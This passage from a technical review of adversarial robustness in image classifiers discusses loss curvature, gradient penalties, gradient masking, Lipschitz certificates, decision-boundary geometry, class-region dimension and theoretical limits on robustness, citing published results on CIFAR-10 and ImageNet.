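The loss in margin has a slope term that grows with ε and a curvature term that grows with ε², so lowering the slope removes a smaller share of the loss as ε grows. Halving the slope from 200 to 100 removes 48% of the loss at 1/255, 36% at 8/255 and only 19% at 32/255. The perturbation needed to change the prediction grows by only about half, whereas it would double without curvature. Even with a slope of zero, a perturbation of 10.2/255 can change the prediction.

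Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived the general formula for L2 perturbations. Let c be the rise in loss needed to flip the label, g the length of the loss gradient, and ν the greatest curvature, meaning the fastest rate at which the slope changes in any direction. If a quadratic approximation of the loss holds, the smallest perturbation that fools the network has a length of at least

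(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = 4, g = 200 and ν = 5,000, this gives the 0.0166 in the example. As g shrinks to zero, the expression approaches √(2c/ν), which depends on curvature alone. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how closely the two directions align on CIFAR-10, using a scale where 1 means identical and two random directions score about 0.02. The score averaged 0.43 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.90 after they fine-tuned the network on adversarial images. An attacker who follows the gradient of the fine-tuned network therefore also moves in a direction of nearly the greatest curvature.

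The gap between one-step and many-step attacks is one sign of how much a network's loss curves. If the loss were linear, a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs would find the worst perturbation, and further steps would gain nothing. At 4/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy against a one-step attack but 0.2% against 20-step PGD, so its loss curves strongly even within that distance. After adversarial fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%, so its loss had become nearly linear within 4/255. For the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255, the gap at 8/255 was about ten points. Curvature would produce a wider gap at larger perturbations, but the networks differ too much for a clean comparison.

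To test whether the loss's lower curvature causes the robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial pictures, adding a penalty on how much the loss's gradient changes between a picture and a nearby point. The resulting ResNet-18 had 36.3% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Low curvature therefore seems to provide much of the protection. Like adversarial training, this penalty acts only at the distances used in training, so the loss can still curve farther out.

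### A gradient penalty that carries over

If curvature limits how much a small gradient helps, a network trained only to have small gradients at natural images should do badly against large perturbations. Early results suggested that such gradient penalties were weak. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, found a penalty on the training points alone ineffective, and got better results by also penalising the gradient at adversarial images. Finlay and Oberman (2019), however, reported in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* that a gradient penalty was competitive with adversarial training on ImageNet.

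The strongest evidence for carry-over comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They started from a pretrained Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer (a network that relates patches of the picture to one another through a mechanism called attention), and trained it for 100 passes through ImageNet to minimise

0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇L‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

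The constant σ = 0.225 converts ε to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. The penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss is 1.5 times what the first-order argument gives for adversarial training at 4/255, so it corresponds to a budget of about 6/255. The network was trained only on natural images, with the usual random crops and colour changes. The comparison network began from the same kind of starting point and was trained adversarially at 4/255 with three PGD steps. The accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack.

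| Swin-B on ImageNet | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |
| Penalty as a share of adversarial training | – | 99% | 98% | 92% |

A heavier penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.5 points. Training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, the penalty gave 39.6% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training, but accuracy on clean images was eight points higher with the penalty.

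Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255, eight times the standard for ImageNet. The accuracy gap between the penalised network and an adversarially trained one grew with ε but stayed under 10 points. Below 12/255, the penalised network's accuracy was at least around 100 times the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. They call this incredibly surprising for a network never trained on perturbed images. The result shows that lowering the slope at natural images protects the network well beyond the range where the first-order argument is reliable.

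It is harder to judge how much the gradient penalty protects against large perturbations. A gap of under 10 points is small when the two networks score 52% and 56%, but if they scored 10% and 19%, the penalised one would be only about half as robust. PGD may also overstate the penalised network's robustness, since at 4/255 it left 54% accuracy, more than two points above the AutoAttack figure. The comparison network was itself trained at 4/255, so the result means that a gradient penalty protects against large perturbations almost as well as small-budget adversarial training does, though neither network keeps most of its accuracy there. The ImageNet model from this group that lost its lead in the tests by Scionis and colleagues is consistent with this, although it may have had adversarial training as well.

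The penalty works as well as it does partly because it also lowers curvature, although its formula has no curvature term. At natural images, the average gradient length was 0.31 for both the penalty-trained and adversarially trained networks, and 28.7 for the ordinary one. The average maximum curvature was 0.79 with the penalty, 0.75 with adversarial training and about a million with ordinary training. By these measures the two robust networks are nearly the same at the original image, but their accuracy under attack at 4/255 differs by 4.5 points.

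To find how the two networks differed, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured slope and curvature along the line from each clean picture to its attacked version. A short way out, the penalised network's curvature rose sharply relative to that of the adversarially trained one, and its gradient and loss then rose faster. The same mechanism as in the invented example therefore appears in a large network, where the slopes start out equal but the predictions flip at different distances.

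The gradient penalty works much better with a smooth activation function, the simple nonlinear step that a network applies between layers. ReLU, the long-standing default, replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero, while newer functions such as GELU are smooth there. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with each. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version reached only 17% accuracy on clean pictures and 6.8% under perturbations of 4/255, while the GELU version reached 60% and 30.0%. With adversarial training, the choice mattered little (31.6% against 32.6%). The gradient jumps at a kink, so following the slope of the penalty may not lower it. This probably explains much of the earlier disappointment with gradient penalties, since most earlier networks used ReLU.

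### Small gradients without robustness

A small loss gradient can also be misleading, as in the CIFAR-10 model whose scores Croce and Hein had to scale down. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Apart from the sign, its gradient is the gradient of the margin times 1/(1 + e^m). In the invented example, that factor is 0.018 and the loss gradient has an L1 norm of 3.6. Multiplying all the network's scores by 19 raises the margin to 76 and its gradient to 3,800, so the ratio of the two, which determines when the prediction flips, is unchanged. But the factor drops to about e^(−76), and the loss gradient shrinks by a factor of roughly 10³⁰. Anyone who measured sensitivity by the loss gradient would wrongly conclude that the network had become extremely robust.

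Something like this happened with defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot et al. (2015) trained one network normally, then trained a second on the first one's class probabilities. They reported that this could reduce gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and that the success rate of attacks fell from 95.9% to 0.5% on MNIST and from 87.9% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon broke the defence with attacks that used the network's scores instead of the flattened loss. The adversarial images still existed, but the earlier attacks usually failed to find them because the gradients they relied on had become too small.

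The general name for this is gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) defines it as a local gradient that does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial images. The gradient need not be small. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B against a one-step attack, its accuracy at one stage was 52% against that attack but under 10% against 100-step PGD. The network had learned to curve its loss surface so that a single gradient step often missed adversarial images that 100 steps could find.

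"Ensemble everything everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that appeared to give robustness without adversarial training. The defence feeds the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise, and attaches a small classifier to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores by rescaling them so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking a middling score for each class, such as the third highest. Under AutoAttack, the defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes.

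More persuasive evidence for the defence came from an attack that started from a blank image, with no limit on the perturbation. When the attack aimed for "cat", it produced recognisably cat-like features. This suggested that attackers could follow the gradients without trouble, and that the network relied on the same features as people do.

Zhang and colleagues found that it had little robustness. When they plotted the loss around a picture, it was full of spikes, mostly because of the random noise. They also ran a check that Zimmermann and colleagues had devised, which alters a network so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial version nearby and then counts how often the attack finds one. The original attack passed only 60% of the time. Their own attack removed the obstacles one at a time:

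| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The tests used 100 images, so each figure is uncertain by several points, but the collapse is far too large to be due to chance. Fort found a bug in the first version of the evaluation that had allowed perturbations beyond the budget. The figures above come from the corrected version.

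The cat-like pictures were evidence about an attack with no limit on perturbation size, where the broad shape of the loss matters and small spikes hardly interfere. At 8/255, the spikes were enough to stop an ordinary attack. Successful optimisation at large sizes therefore did not prove that the tests at small sizes were sound.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align its gradients with the edges in the picture, without penalising the size of the gradients, and it reached 35% robust accuracy at 4/255. They conclude that gradients that look meaningful to people directly cause robustness, but their experiment shows only that one way of producing such gradients helps. The model in "Ensemble everything everywhere" also had such gradients and was barely robust, so the gradients can't be sufficient for robustness.

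Checks by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make it unlikely that their main result is also due to masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network would get around a masked gradient, but they worked less well than direct attacks. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as ε grew. The penalised network is an ordinary one, without the random noise and unusual scoring rule that caused AutoAttack to fail in the other case.

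### Bounding the slope over a region

Both problems, curvature and masking, arise from judging a network by its slope at one point. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on the slope everywhere. The scores F of a classifier have Lipschitz constant L if, for any two pictures x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

A guaranteed radius follows in two steps. A perturbation of L2 length r changes the whole list of scores by at most Lr. The margin is the difference between two entries of that list, and the most it can lose is √2·Lr, when one entry falls and the other rises by equal amounts. So the label cannot change as long as r is below

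m/(√2·L).

This is the certified radius for the L2 norm given in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). Computing it takes a single run of the network, and if L is correct, no attack within that radius can change the predicted class.

A bound over a limited region works the same way. In the invented example, the slope along the attack is 200 + 5,000ε, which reaches 283 at the flip. If the slope does not exceed 283 anywhere within that distance of the picture, the guarantee is 4/283 = 0.0141, which is below the true flip at 0.0166. The slope at the picture gave an estimate of 0.020, which was too high.

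Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, which by the formula means a margin of only 0.34. The second network's label is therefore safe over more than three times the distance, even though its margin is 30 times smaller.

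An ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is unknown, and the simple estimate, the product of the constants of its layers, is usually far too high to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is 1 by design, often with weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so this guarantee is not available for a network like Swin-B, whatever its gradients at natural pictures. (Averaging a classifier's answers over random noise, known as randomized smoothing, also yields a Lipschitz bound.)

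The best recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which compares its network with BRONet, a leading 2025 design. The table gives the share of test images that each network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. Both networks were trained with additional computer-generated images.

| Network and dataset | No perturbation | L2 radius 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) |
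|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt loses 37 points of accuracy by an L2 radius of 0.42, which is still inside the usual benchmark budget of 0.5. That radius covers every L∞ perturbation up to about 2/255, a quarter of the standard L∞ budget. All of these guarantees therefore concern small perturbations. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 also shrinks as the radius grows. LipNeXt, which has more than seven times as many weights as the 2025 model, is 5.5 points ahead of it on clean CIFAR-10 images, 3.4 points ahead at a radius of 36/255, and little more than one point ahead at the two larger radii.

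The decline is even steeper on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two radii because the same training choices would not suit both. The network for a radius of 36/255 classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly, and 41.2% are certified. For a radius of 1, a third of the usual L2 budget, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%. The certificates themselves may account for some of the decline, because they assume that the scores change at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, which rarely happens.

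Guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the bound on L. Brau and colleagues point out that a common method for estimating how much a layer stretches its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. They describe a flawed program that certified a network as robust on 98.4% of MNIST test pictures at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks found many adversarial pictures within that radius. They add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its bound depends on rounding errors throughout the computation.

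Lowering L further would not help by itself. Suppose two pictures of different classes lie a distance D apart. Between them, the difference between the two class scores must go from favouring one class to favouring the other. It can change by at most √2·L·D, so the two margins together cannot exceed this. Halving L also halves the largest possible margins, so the largest possible certified radii stay the same. Any gain has to come from using the available distance better, and training can use it in different ways. Without additional training pictures, the 2022 design AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 108/255, while the larger version of LipNeXt certifies 43.3% under the same conditions. But AOL classifies only 71.6% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

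*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a network's last layer. That layer usually multiplies the features, the numbers the earlier layers compute from the image, by a set of weights for each class. Wang compares it with a layer that picks the class whose typical features are nearest in L2 distance. The distance-based layer reacts less to changes in the features, which makes it more robust but worse at telling similar classes apart. When Wang put the plain version of this layer into a leading ImageNet model, accuracy at 4/255 fell by 3.2 points.

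A hybrid that also uses the ordinary layer's predictions did better, raising the robust accuracy of four published CIFAR-10 models by 1.6 to 5.6 points at 8/255 while lowering clean accuracy by about 1 to 2.5 points. An early version's apparent robustness came from gradient masking, so Wang attacked the final version through two substitute networks with usable gradients. The gains are small enough that a better attack could remove them, and the tests cover only standard perturbation budgets.

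Limiting the sensitivity of the last layer alone will also probably help little against larger perturbations. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out that the earlier layers can turn an arbitrarily small change in the pixels into an arbitrarily large change in the features. A guarantee about features therefore carries over to pixels only if the sensitivity of the earlier layers is also bounded.

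## How close are a classifier's class regions to ordinary images?

A classifier divides the cube of all possible images into class regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and the two highest scores are equal. A large perturbation can move an image outside the neighbourhood that training shapes, and whether it succeeds then depends on where the other regions lie. An ordinary attack finds one nearby point on the boundary, so it doesn't show whether the boundary is close in only one direction or in many.

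### Many directions to the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for many close points around each picture. Their optimiser first looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It then looks for the shortest one at right angles (orthogonal) to the first, then the shortest one orthogonal to both, and so on. The k-th perturbation δₖ approximately solves

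minimise ‖δₖ‖₂, such that the network misclassifies x + δₖ, all values stay between 0 and 1, and δₖ·δⱼ = 0 for every earlier δⱼ.

The optimiser can miss a shorter perturbation, so the lengths it finds are upper bounds. Paiton and colleagues ran it until it had 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, all of which the networks classified correctly. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the number of pictures, out of 100, that stay correct after a perturbation of a given length. (It divides the published accuracies by each network's accuracy on clean pictures.)

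| L2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, the boundary is about 0.1 from a typical picture, and every picture has at least ten orthogonal directions that reach it within 0.5. Adversarial training with perturbations of length 0.5 moves the nearest boundary point to between 0.5 and 1 from a typical picture. Few pictures then have ten orthogonal directions that reach the boundary within 0.5, but 81 of the 100 do within 2. Larger perturbations can therefore cross the boundary in many directions, not just one.

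The optimiser found 50 directions for every picture, so the boundary must bend around the picture, unless the search often missed the shortest perturbation by a wide margin. If the boundary with one other class were flat, the shortest perturbation would meet it at a right angle, and every direction orthogonal to that perturbation would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. Nine flat boundaries, one for each other class, would therefore allow at most nine directions.

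Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random mixtures of these directions for each picture. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they mixed in more directions, which is evidence against the old idea that adversarial images sit in small isolated pockets. However, they left out mixtures that met the boundary only at impossible pixel values, below 0 or above 1. These made up as much as 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. The averages therefore make the boundary seem closer on all sides than it is, although an attacker has to respect the same pixel limits.

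A much larger network, WideResNet-70, gave similar results, and the training method affected the results far more than the architecture did. The perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but only beyond the 50th for the ordinarily trained one. Both architectures date from 2020 or earlier.

Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends. At any boundary point, the principal curvatures describe the bending in each direction along the surface, and a curvature of κ corresponds to a circle of radius 1/κ. A surface in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. They are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, a matrix that depends on the first and second derivatives of the difference between two class scores. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so the researchers trained their networks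 with a smoother activation function.

The ordinary network's boundary curved much more than the adversarially trained network's, and the curvature was strongest in the directions the attack had found. Adversarial training flattened the boundary most where it passes close to an image, and less at the more distant boundary points between one test image and another. This fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training lowers curvature mainly at the distances it covers.

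### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues studied class regions as a whole. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible pictures that the network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}, with D = 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

To draw a sample from this set, they start with a picture of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the log-probability of c, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the confidence passes 90%. After collecting up to a million samples, they compute the variances λ₁, …, λ_D along the principal axes of the samples, and from these the participation ratio:

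PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. It is an effective dimension because it measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. Strictly speaking, every such region is 3,072-dimensional, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the confidence above 90%.

The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, was about 150 for the most robust networks and 20 to 24 for photographs. For the ordinary network it gave only a lower bound of 500, because this method underestimates high dimensions.

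Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from the *RobustBench* collection, the dimension fell as robust accuracy at 8/255 rose. Salvatore and colleagues plot a clear trend but give no correlation coefficient. None of the networks had been trained to lower the dimension. The same trend appeared on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528 and photographs had a ratio of about 20. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, had a ratio above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and an equally high ratio for a string of meaningless letters.

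A simple model suggests why dimension might matter. Suppose a class region is a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and is completely flat in the rest. Its centre and a test point are both random points in the cube. The expected squared difference between them is 1/6 per direction, and the ellipsoid can't cover any of this in the D − d directions where it is flat. In the other d directions, the test point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a distance R of that, where R is the root mean square of its half-axes. So

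expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})².

For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues drew the half-axes at random between 6 and 30, which gives the full-dimensional ellipsoid about the volume they estimated for the ordinary network's region. In simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. They conclude that an ordinary network is fragile because each class region fills so much of the space that every picture is close to all the regions.

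### Does dimension explain fragility?

The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but its distances are much larger than those at which attacks succeed. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, which is the longest perturbation possible at 32/255. In the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues measured, the boundary was about 0.1 from a typical picture, some 70 times closer. Real networks' regions must therefore come close to pictures for reasons the ellipsoid leaves out, such as the bending of the boundary.

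The model also fits the most robust networks poorly. It gives a squared distance of about 470 for d = 250 and about 510 for d = 10, which correspond to distances of 21.7 and 22.6. Lowering the dimension of the most robust networks to that of photographs would therefore increase the distance by only 4%. Yet perturbations at 8/255, none longer than 1.74, still fool the best of these networks on more than a quarter of the pictures. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the remaining fragility to the remaining gap in dimension, but their model implies that closing this gap would make little difference.

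One of the 18 networks is hard to reconcile with the theory. It has 43% robust accuracy, yet the participation ratio of its "frog" region is 3,016, nearly the same as for the undefended network. If a region that large were close to every picture, an attacker could make the network classify almost any picture as a frog with a small perturbation, and robust accuracy would be near zero.

The correlation across networks does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training could lower both separately, for example by reducing the slope of the scores everywhere. The 90% threshold could also produce the correlation. Ordinary networks are usually at least 95% confident about test pictures they classify correctly, whereas robust ones are only 60–70% confident. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore inside the ordinary network's "cat" manifold and outside the robust network's.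 Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would shrink its manifolds without changing its labels or its robust accuracy. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold according to its confidence on real pictures.

In a second test, Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the noise had to move before the network became confident. The squared distance was near zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones, as they had predicted. But they calculated dimension and distance from the same samples, so the two are not independent. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 for the ordinary network mostly reflects noise that had barely moved. The test is good evidence that confident regions lie close to random noise, but weaker evidence that their dimension explains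 why.

A class region could be close to noise but far from photographs, so Salvatore and colleagues also started the search from natural pictures of other classes. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks, although the published comparison covers only the "truck" class. All these distances are upper bounds, because the search follows the gradient to 90% confidence in a chosen class and does not look for the shortest route to any wrong label. A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24, many times longer than the perturbations that fool the same robust networks.

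Two of the same researchers, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, found the opposite trend in an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). The study estimated the dimension of class regions by cutting through the space of images with random flat slices of different dimensions. It concluded that more accurate networks, and networks more robust to corrupted data, have higher-dimensional class regions. Both results can be true, because the methods differ and robustness to corruption is not the same as robustness to attack. If both are true, a low dimension is not a sign of robustness in general.

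Tests with large perturbations would help distinguish the theory from explanations based on slope. The dimension of a region is a property of the whole space, so it should matter more as the attacker moves farther from the original image. If two networks have the same accuracy at 8/255, the one with lower-dimensional regions should be more accurate at 16/255 and beyond. Nobody seems to have tested this, since the comparison of 18 networks used robust accuracy only at 8/255.

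The theory could first be tested without training new models. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model by Addepalli and colleagues performed about the same at 8/255 as a model from a public software library, but did better over the curve as a whole. The theory therefore predicts a lower dimension for the Addepalli model. Salvatore and colleagues included models from both sources in their study. One pair would be weak evidence, but the same comparison could cover many leaderboard models.

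Salvatore and colleagues also see adversarial examples as a problem of alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that a network's concept of a cat includes a vast number of pictures that no person would call a cat. They call this mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and they argue that no network can become robust until its class regions have dimensions as low as those of people's own concepts. They see this problem as a warm-up for aligning AI systems more generally, where the space of possible inputs is also enormous.

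Their best evidence for this reading comes from the samples, nearly all of which look like noise to a person, even for quite robust networks. Recognisable animals appear only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks, such as the deer, dog and horse regions of a network with 71% robust accuracy, which have participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. But a low dimension does not guarantee agreement with people, since the main directions in which a robust network's samples vary match those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

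The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset, whereas the figure for a network describes every image it would accept. A person would still recognise a cat under faint static, in a cartoon or in negative colours. The set of pictures that people confidently call cats is therefore much larger than the set of cat photographs, and nobody has measured its dimension in the same way.

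### Does high dimension make robustness impossible?

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the number of pixel values in the input, regardless of the network. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested this by shrinking the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to the program that made them. For each dataset they trained 64 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four image sizes and four kinds of training or preprocessing, including adversarial training.

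They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20 from the smallest pictures to the largest. The table converts their figures into a typical change per value (the root mean square) and a total L2 length.

| Dataset | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
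|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as images get larger. The change needed per value does get smaller, and this is the better guide to what a person would notice. But the total L2 distance to the class boundary increases in all three datasets, because the large images have 39 times as many values.

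Even for the most robust networks, the other wrong class regions are not much farther from an image than the nearest one. Averaged over all target classes, the perturbation needed to push an image into a chosen class was only about 1.5 to 2 times as long as the one needed to push it into the easiest wrong class.

These results might seem to confirm a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine. It concerns any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. The chance that a picture from the class is either misclassified already or vulnerable to a perturbation of L2 length ε is at least

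1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class's pictures reach anywhere in the cube. If U is moderate, nearly every picture is vulnerable to a perturbation of length 2 or 3, whatever the classifier.

For real pictures, U is extremely large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the tightest box they could around each class, aligned with its principal axes, and found that the box's volume shrinks at least exponentially with the number of values n. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the volume averaged about e^(−0.80n), so U is at least about e^2,458. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for ε below about 28, which is more than the distance between two random pictures. The volumes are rough because the researchers had to fill out the classes with flipped, cropped and filtered copies, but the gap is far too large for this to change the conclusion. Attacks did get easier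 as image size grew in their experiments, but the researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or neural network design.

A limit that needs no assumption about the data comes from Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*. It covers any classifier and any class that contains at most half of all possible pictures. For pictures of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value, the share of the class that is safe from every L2 perturbation of length

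c + 2n√h/2^b

is less than 2e^(−c²/2). With CIFAR-10's values (n = 32, h = 3, b = 8), fewer than half of the pictures in the class can be safe at a length of 2.1, and fewer than 1% at 3.7. Below about 1.6 the formula sets no limit at all, so despite the paper's title it does not rule out robustness at the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

The proof treats each possible image as a point in a network and links two points if their images differ in exactly one value. Any set of at most half the points has many neighbours outside it, so most of its members are only a few links from its boundary. For L2 distance, Dai and Gifford get a tighter limit from a similar property of the continuous cube.

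This limit is calculated over every possible image in a class, and almost all of those look like static. Ordinary photographs are such a tiny fraction that a classifier could be robust on all of them without contradicting the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't limit robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, even for large perturbations.

Dai and Gifford also show that the limit is close to the best possible when perturbations are measured by how many pixel values the attacker changes. A classifier that adds up all the pixel values and answers only "dark" or "bright" comes within a constant factor of the limit. A classifier can therefore be close to the most robust possible by this measure and still be nearly useless, because it ignores everything about an image except its total brightness.

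The theorem also applies to people. Suppose someone labels every picture that shows something recognisable and leaves the rest unlabelled. Most possible pictures are static, so fewer than half get labels, and by the theorem a small perturbation can turn most of the labelled pictures into ones the person would leave unlabelled. Dai and Gifford illustrate the reverse with a thin line drawing of a parachute, which changes few pixels but makes a person see a parachute when it is laid over static or a photograph. A classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer under such perturbations.

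## What if a large perturbation changes what the picture shows?

If someone draws on a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong, but robust accuracy counts its answer as correct. When perturbations are large enough to change what the picture shows, a classifier with very low sensitivity to them may do worse than an ordinary one.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

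Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the problem with an oracle O. This is an imaginary function that returns the label people would give to any picture, or ⊥ ("none") if they would recognise none of the classes. Let x be a picture that the classifier f correctly labels y. A sensitivity-based adversarial example is a picture x* within the budget for which

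f(x*) ≠ f(x).

This is the usual kind of adversarial example, and the definition assumes that people would still label the picture y. An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture x* within the budget for which

f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) is neither y nor ⊥.

In an invariance-based adversarial example, a perturbation changes the class people see, but the classifier's answer stays the same. The definition must limit the size of the perturbation, because otherwise any ordinary 8 that the classifier misreads as a 3 would count as an invariance-based example for every 3 in the dataset.

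The length of the shortest label-changing perturbation of x is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }.

### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues show that making a classifier robust up to ε*(x) and no further is not enough whenever the norm does not match human judgement. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every picture x, all pictures with the same label as x are closer to x than any picture with a different label. The L2 norm is not aligned. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of L2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

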